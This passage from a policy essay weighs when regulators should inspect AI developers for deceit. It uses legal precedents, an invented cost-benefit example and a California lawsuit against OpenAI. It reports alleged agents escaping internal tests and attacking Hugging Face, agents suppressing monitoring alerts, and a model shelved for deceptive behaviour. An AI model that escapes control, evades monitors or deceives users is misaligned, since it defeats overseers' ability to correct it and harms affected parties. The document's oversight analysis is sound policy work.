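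Over-claiming privilege should count as evidence of untrustworthiness only after a judge has rejected the claims, as judges did with Apple and Meta. Valid claims should not count against a developer at all. In *Knorr-Bremse v. Dana* (2004), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ended a rule that let juries assume that a company withholding its lawyer's opinion had received an unfavorable one. The court feared that the rule discouraged frank legal advice. An inspection law that treated privilege as suspicious would have the same effect.

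### What other inspectors have to show

Other fields have already had to decide how much evidence an inspector needs.

| Inspection | Proof required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US building or workplace inspection | Specific evidence of a violation, or selection under a neutral plan | A judge, if the owner refuses entry |
| Corporate monitor | Usually admitted or proven wrongdoing, and a continuing need for supervision | Prosecutors by agreement with the company, or a sentencing judge |
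| Special nuclear inspection | The state's information is not adequate to verify its declarations | The inspectorate and the state; the inspectorate's board if they disagree |
| Chemical-weapons challenge inspection | A member state's stated concern about a possible breach | The inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it |
| Escalating enforcement | Failure to respond to a milder measure | The regulator, with courts for heavier penalties |

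In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco man refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The US Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant, but that the inspectors didn't need evidence about his particular home to get one. The age of the building or the time since the last inspection might be enough.

The Court applied the same reasoning to businesses in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). When a workplace safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, its president asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. He turned the inspector away, and the Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant. But a judge could issue one even without a complaint, if the agency had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

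These cases weaken the claim that inspection without suspicion is inherently unfair. The Court worried that inspectors would be free to single out anyone. Agencies can obtain documents even more easily. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court said that an agency could investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody was breaking the law, as long as it asked for relevant material within its authority.

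Corporate monitors are usually appointed only after a company has admitted wrongdoing. Volkswagen, for example, accepted one for three years when it pleaded guilty in 2017 over its emissions software. Waiting for an admission is too demanding a standard when the purpose of an inspection is to find out whether a developer lied. Monitors are better suited to checking whether a company has fixed its problems. Even then, settlements normally let the company withhold privileged material, including its lawyers' advice.

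The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can ask for a special inspection by showing that a country's account of its nuclear material is inadequate. It doesn't have to prove that the country is building a bomb. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so more than once, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. The agency asked for a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors still couldn't get into the sites.

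Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of another, and inspectors can arrive in the country on only 12 hours' notice. The host can cover equipment, log off computers and limit access to particular rooms, but must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that accuses another may have to reveal its intelligence, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. An AI law that relied on rival developers to report one another could fail for similar reasons, so the power to request an inspection should belong to a body whose job is to use it.

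In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence. The regulator returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. Most cases should end in the early stages, because companies know that harsher measures can follow. For AI, a regulator might start with written questions and a demand for a few logs, then move to interviews and an on-site search if necessary. This spares honest developers most of the burden, but a regulator can only escalate against misconduct it has noticed.

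### An illustration with invented figures

Courts weigh these interests in words. In *Camara*, the Supreme Court described "balancing the need to search against the invasion which the search entails". The same idea fits in a line: inspect if

p × d × L > C,

where p is the chance that an assessment contains a material misstatement, meaning one that would change a reader's view of the danger. The chance that inspection finds and corrects it is d, L is the loss avoided if it does, and C is the full cost of inspecting, including staff time, delay and the risk of leaks.

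Suppose an inspection of Larkfield costs $10 million, has an even chance of finding and correcting a misstatement, and would avoid a $500 million loss if it succeeded. Inspection is then worthwhile if

p > 10 / (0.5 × 500) = 4%.

If 2 per cent of assessments like Larkfield's contain a material misstatement, inspection avoids an expected loss of $5 million but costs $10 million. Then a former employee gives an official a log that seems to contradict Larkfield's summary. If such a signal is eight times as likely when there is a misstatement as when there isn't, the odds of a misstatement rise from 2:98 to 16:98, and p becomes 16/114, or about 14 per cent. The expected benefit of inspection is now $35 million. A signal only twice as likely when there is a misstatement would have raised p to 3.9 per cent, just below the 4 per cent at which the expected benefit equals the cost.

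If the avoidable loss were $2 billion, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. The original 2 per cent would already exceed it, so officials could justify inspecting Larkfield without any signal. People may therefore disagree about whether the evidence against a developer is strong enough because they disagree about how much harm its models could do.

The threshold also depends on d, the chance that inspectors will find and correct a misstatement. If Larkfield restricts the inspectors until d is only one in ten, the threshold for the $500 million case rises to 20 per cent, and the former employee's log is no longer enough to justify the visit. A developer could therefore escape inspection by making it useless, so officials should respond to such restrictions by demanding better access. They could also start with a smaller request. Asking for the list of tests, at a cost of $1 million and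 with a 20 per cent chance of success, would be worthwhile at a p of just over 1 per cent.

Officials should count signals that share a source only once, such as a news story and a lawsuit that both rely on the same leaked log. The formula leaves out deterrence, which would favour inspection, and the rights of the company and its staff. A large enough L could seem to justify searching everyone all the time, so inspections still need a legal limit.

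### California's case against OpenAI

California has made the most detailed public accusations against a frontier developer, OpenAI. The state's dealings with the company escalated roughly as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The California Department of Justice announced a formal investigation in August 2026, the subpoena followed in September, and the state sued on November 16.

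The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means the state believes them but has yet to prove them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

California's main allegation corresponds to the strongest trigger. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. Seeing and ignoring those signs while the company kept reassuring people could support a finding of dishonesty, whereas missing them would be incompetence. The state also reports OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when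 Hugging Face told it, which fits incompetence better.

A verdict might not settle whether OpenAI lied. California's Unfair Competition Law covers statements that are likely to deceive the public, and the state could win without proving that the company meant to deceive.

The firmest evidence is OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office, as described by the state, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports California's statement that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, so an inspector would want the date, log and consequences of each one before drawing any conclusion from the total.

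California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, discouraged employees from speaking up about safety and obstructed the investigation. It says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The lawsuit came only seven weeks after the September subpoena, and companies often need longer to search their files and argue about scope. OpenAI has less excuse for leaving out the incident details, because it had evidently counted the incidents.

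OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. That may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was no worse than its rivals', but it is a weak objection to inspection because it suggests that someone should inspect the rivals too.

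The admission alone would justify a narrow inspection of the list of incidents, the logs, and any alerts staff received before the Hugging Face attack. It doesn't show that OpenAI lied, and an inspector shouldn't start by assuming it did.

### Resignations and dismissals

Several safety researchers left the leading developers in the autumn of 2026, but their complaints are not evidence of deceit. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He gave up money to leave, since he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and his shares had not vested. But according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what the company would do as the race intensified. He was well placed to make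 that prediction, but it gives an inspector no particular statement to check.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply is a worrying sign about the technology but a mildly reassuring one about the company's honesty, since a firm that was silencing its staff would hardly welcome such a remark from a senior scientist.

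David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more on safety assessments. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and helped draft the company's preparedness framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that OpenAI was hurrying from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him on the "unimpeded optimism" behind OpenAI's approach to safety. These complaints are about competence and culture, but an inspector should still interview him because he would know whether anyone had softened a report before publication.

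OpenAI dismissed three other researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on October 1. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company had suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

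The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI deny leaking information. In an open letter described in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they say the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they may discuss with outside experts. OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

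Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI may have had good grounds for them and still frightened the remaining staff, which would make any later review less reliable. Private interviews with the people who now deal with outside evaluators would be a proportionate response. The evidence about the dismissals doesn't yet justify a search of OpenAI's safety files.

### OpenAI's pledge and its restraint

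OpenAI may also have broken a promise about inspection itself. Its November agreements appear to give evaluators less access than Altman had pledged, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. Transluce, one of the four evaluators, has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed.

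The innocent explanation is that the programme has only begun. The company titled the announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and thezvi hopes it will lead to fuller access. Altman's promise has no deadline, which makes it harder to enforce and means it is too early to call it broken. The case for calling it broken will be stronger if a second phase has the same limits.

Other conduct counts in OpenAI's favour. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. In a separate account of its safeguards, OpenAI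 says it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

A company that delays a product because of a bad test result is probably less likely to be hiding similar results. In the invented Larkfield example, if a developer with a misstatement to hide were half as likely to delay the product as one without, the delay would reduce p from 14 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, which is still above the 4 per cent threshold.

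The restraint also has limited relevance to California's allegations, because a developer that is careful about the models it releases can still be careless in internal testing. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

### Deceit that only an inspection would reveal

If inspectors need evidence of deceit before they can inspect, they may do so too late or never, because the evidence is often in files they can't see. Nobody outside Larkfield knows that the twelfth series exists. California faces the same difficulty. In the passage quoted by the Associated Press, it says the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's lack of transparency.

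Using the earlier figures, suppose 20 of 1,000 assessments contain a material misstatement. A warning signal appears in 40 per cent of the misstated assessments and 5 per cent of the others, so it is eight times as likely when an assessment is misstated, as in the Larkfield example. Inspectors who follow the signal will open 57 assessments, of which 8 are misstated and 49 are not. They will never open the other 12 misstated ones. If they have an even chance of correcting each misstated assessment they open, they will correct about 4. The signal is strong enough to justify each inspection, but relying on it leaves about 16 of the 20 misstated assessments uncorrected.

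Some evidence does reach outsiders. Hugging Face noticed that something had attacked it, and a former employee may feel obliged to report a problem even without a copy of the file. But victims can report only incidents that affect them, and a suppressed test result has not yet harmed anyone. Employees can report such results if they feel safe to speak. Silencing staff therefore does extra damage when inspections require evidence to trigger them, because it cuts off a source of that evidence.

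Basing inspections on evidence of untrustworthiness can also reward secrecy. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and the Associated Press reports that California cited the disclosure in its lawsuit. A developer that had published nothing would have given the state less to cite. An inspection law could reduce this problem by narrowing inspections and lowering penalties for developers that promptly self-report, as American environmental regulators have done.

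The objection has two good answers. One is to require less evidence for a limited first look than for a full search. Similarly, under the crime-fraud rule, a judge can read disputed documents on less evidence than an opponent needs to obtain them. The other is to keep some inspections routine. The agency that caught the discrepancy in North Korea's declaration had ordinary inspectors there taking samples, and without those samples it would have had much less reason to ask for more. In Europe, the AI Office can already start by requesting documents, without needing any grounds for suspicion.

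The objection therefore succeeds against a system that inspects only for cause. For-cause inspection is still useful for investigating more deeply or quickly when routine checks, staff or victims reveal a possible problem.

### A fair procedure

A developer under suspicion may be innocent, and even a guilty one is entitled to keep some secrets. Any inspection procedure also has to work quickly, because logs are easy to delete.

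Notice should come in two stages. In Larkfield's case, an official would first order the company to preserve the test register, logs and messages about the twelfth series. A day or two later, Larkfield would receive a written statement of the suspected fault and the evidence for it, without any names that would expose an employee. If there were good reason to expect someone to destroy evidence, a judge could authorise entry without warning.

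The official who suspects Larkfield shouldn't also decide whether to inspect it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police demand hotel guest records on the spot. The Court held that, except in emergencies, hotel owners must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before handing over the records. For an AI developer, that decision-maker could be a judge with a technical adviser or a panel that neither the regulator nor the industry controls. Neutrality matters most when the official is a politician with a grievance against the company, or has already sued it.

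The order should name the questions, model, dates and kinds of record it covers. Inspectors at Larkfield could examine all the monitoring tests for the release and interview the people who ran them, but they couldn't see the company's plans for future products or the lawyer's advice. If they found signs of a second problem, they could ask the judge or panel to widen the order. The developer shouldn't set these limits itself. Under the terms of METR's inquiry at OpenAI, for example, investigators couldn't examine the company's own response to the incident.

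Larkfield should be able to appeal within days. While the appeal is pending, inspectors could take sealed copies of the evidence but not read them, so the company can still argue against disclosure but has no time to alter its files. An appeal shouldn't automatically delay urgent measures to contain a dangerous model.

The inspection also needs a time limit, perhaps 60 days, after which officials must either publish a finding or show new evidence to continue. A developer that has admitted serious misconduct might need a monitor for years, but suspicion alone can't justify that. If the inspectors found that a software fault had caused all six failures and that Larkfield had honestly thought them irrelevant, officials should clear the company of deceit in the published finding and still explain why the summary was wrong.
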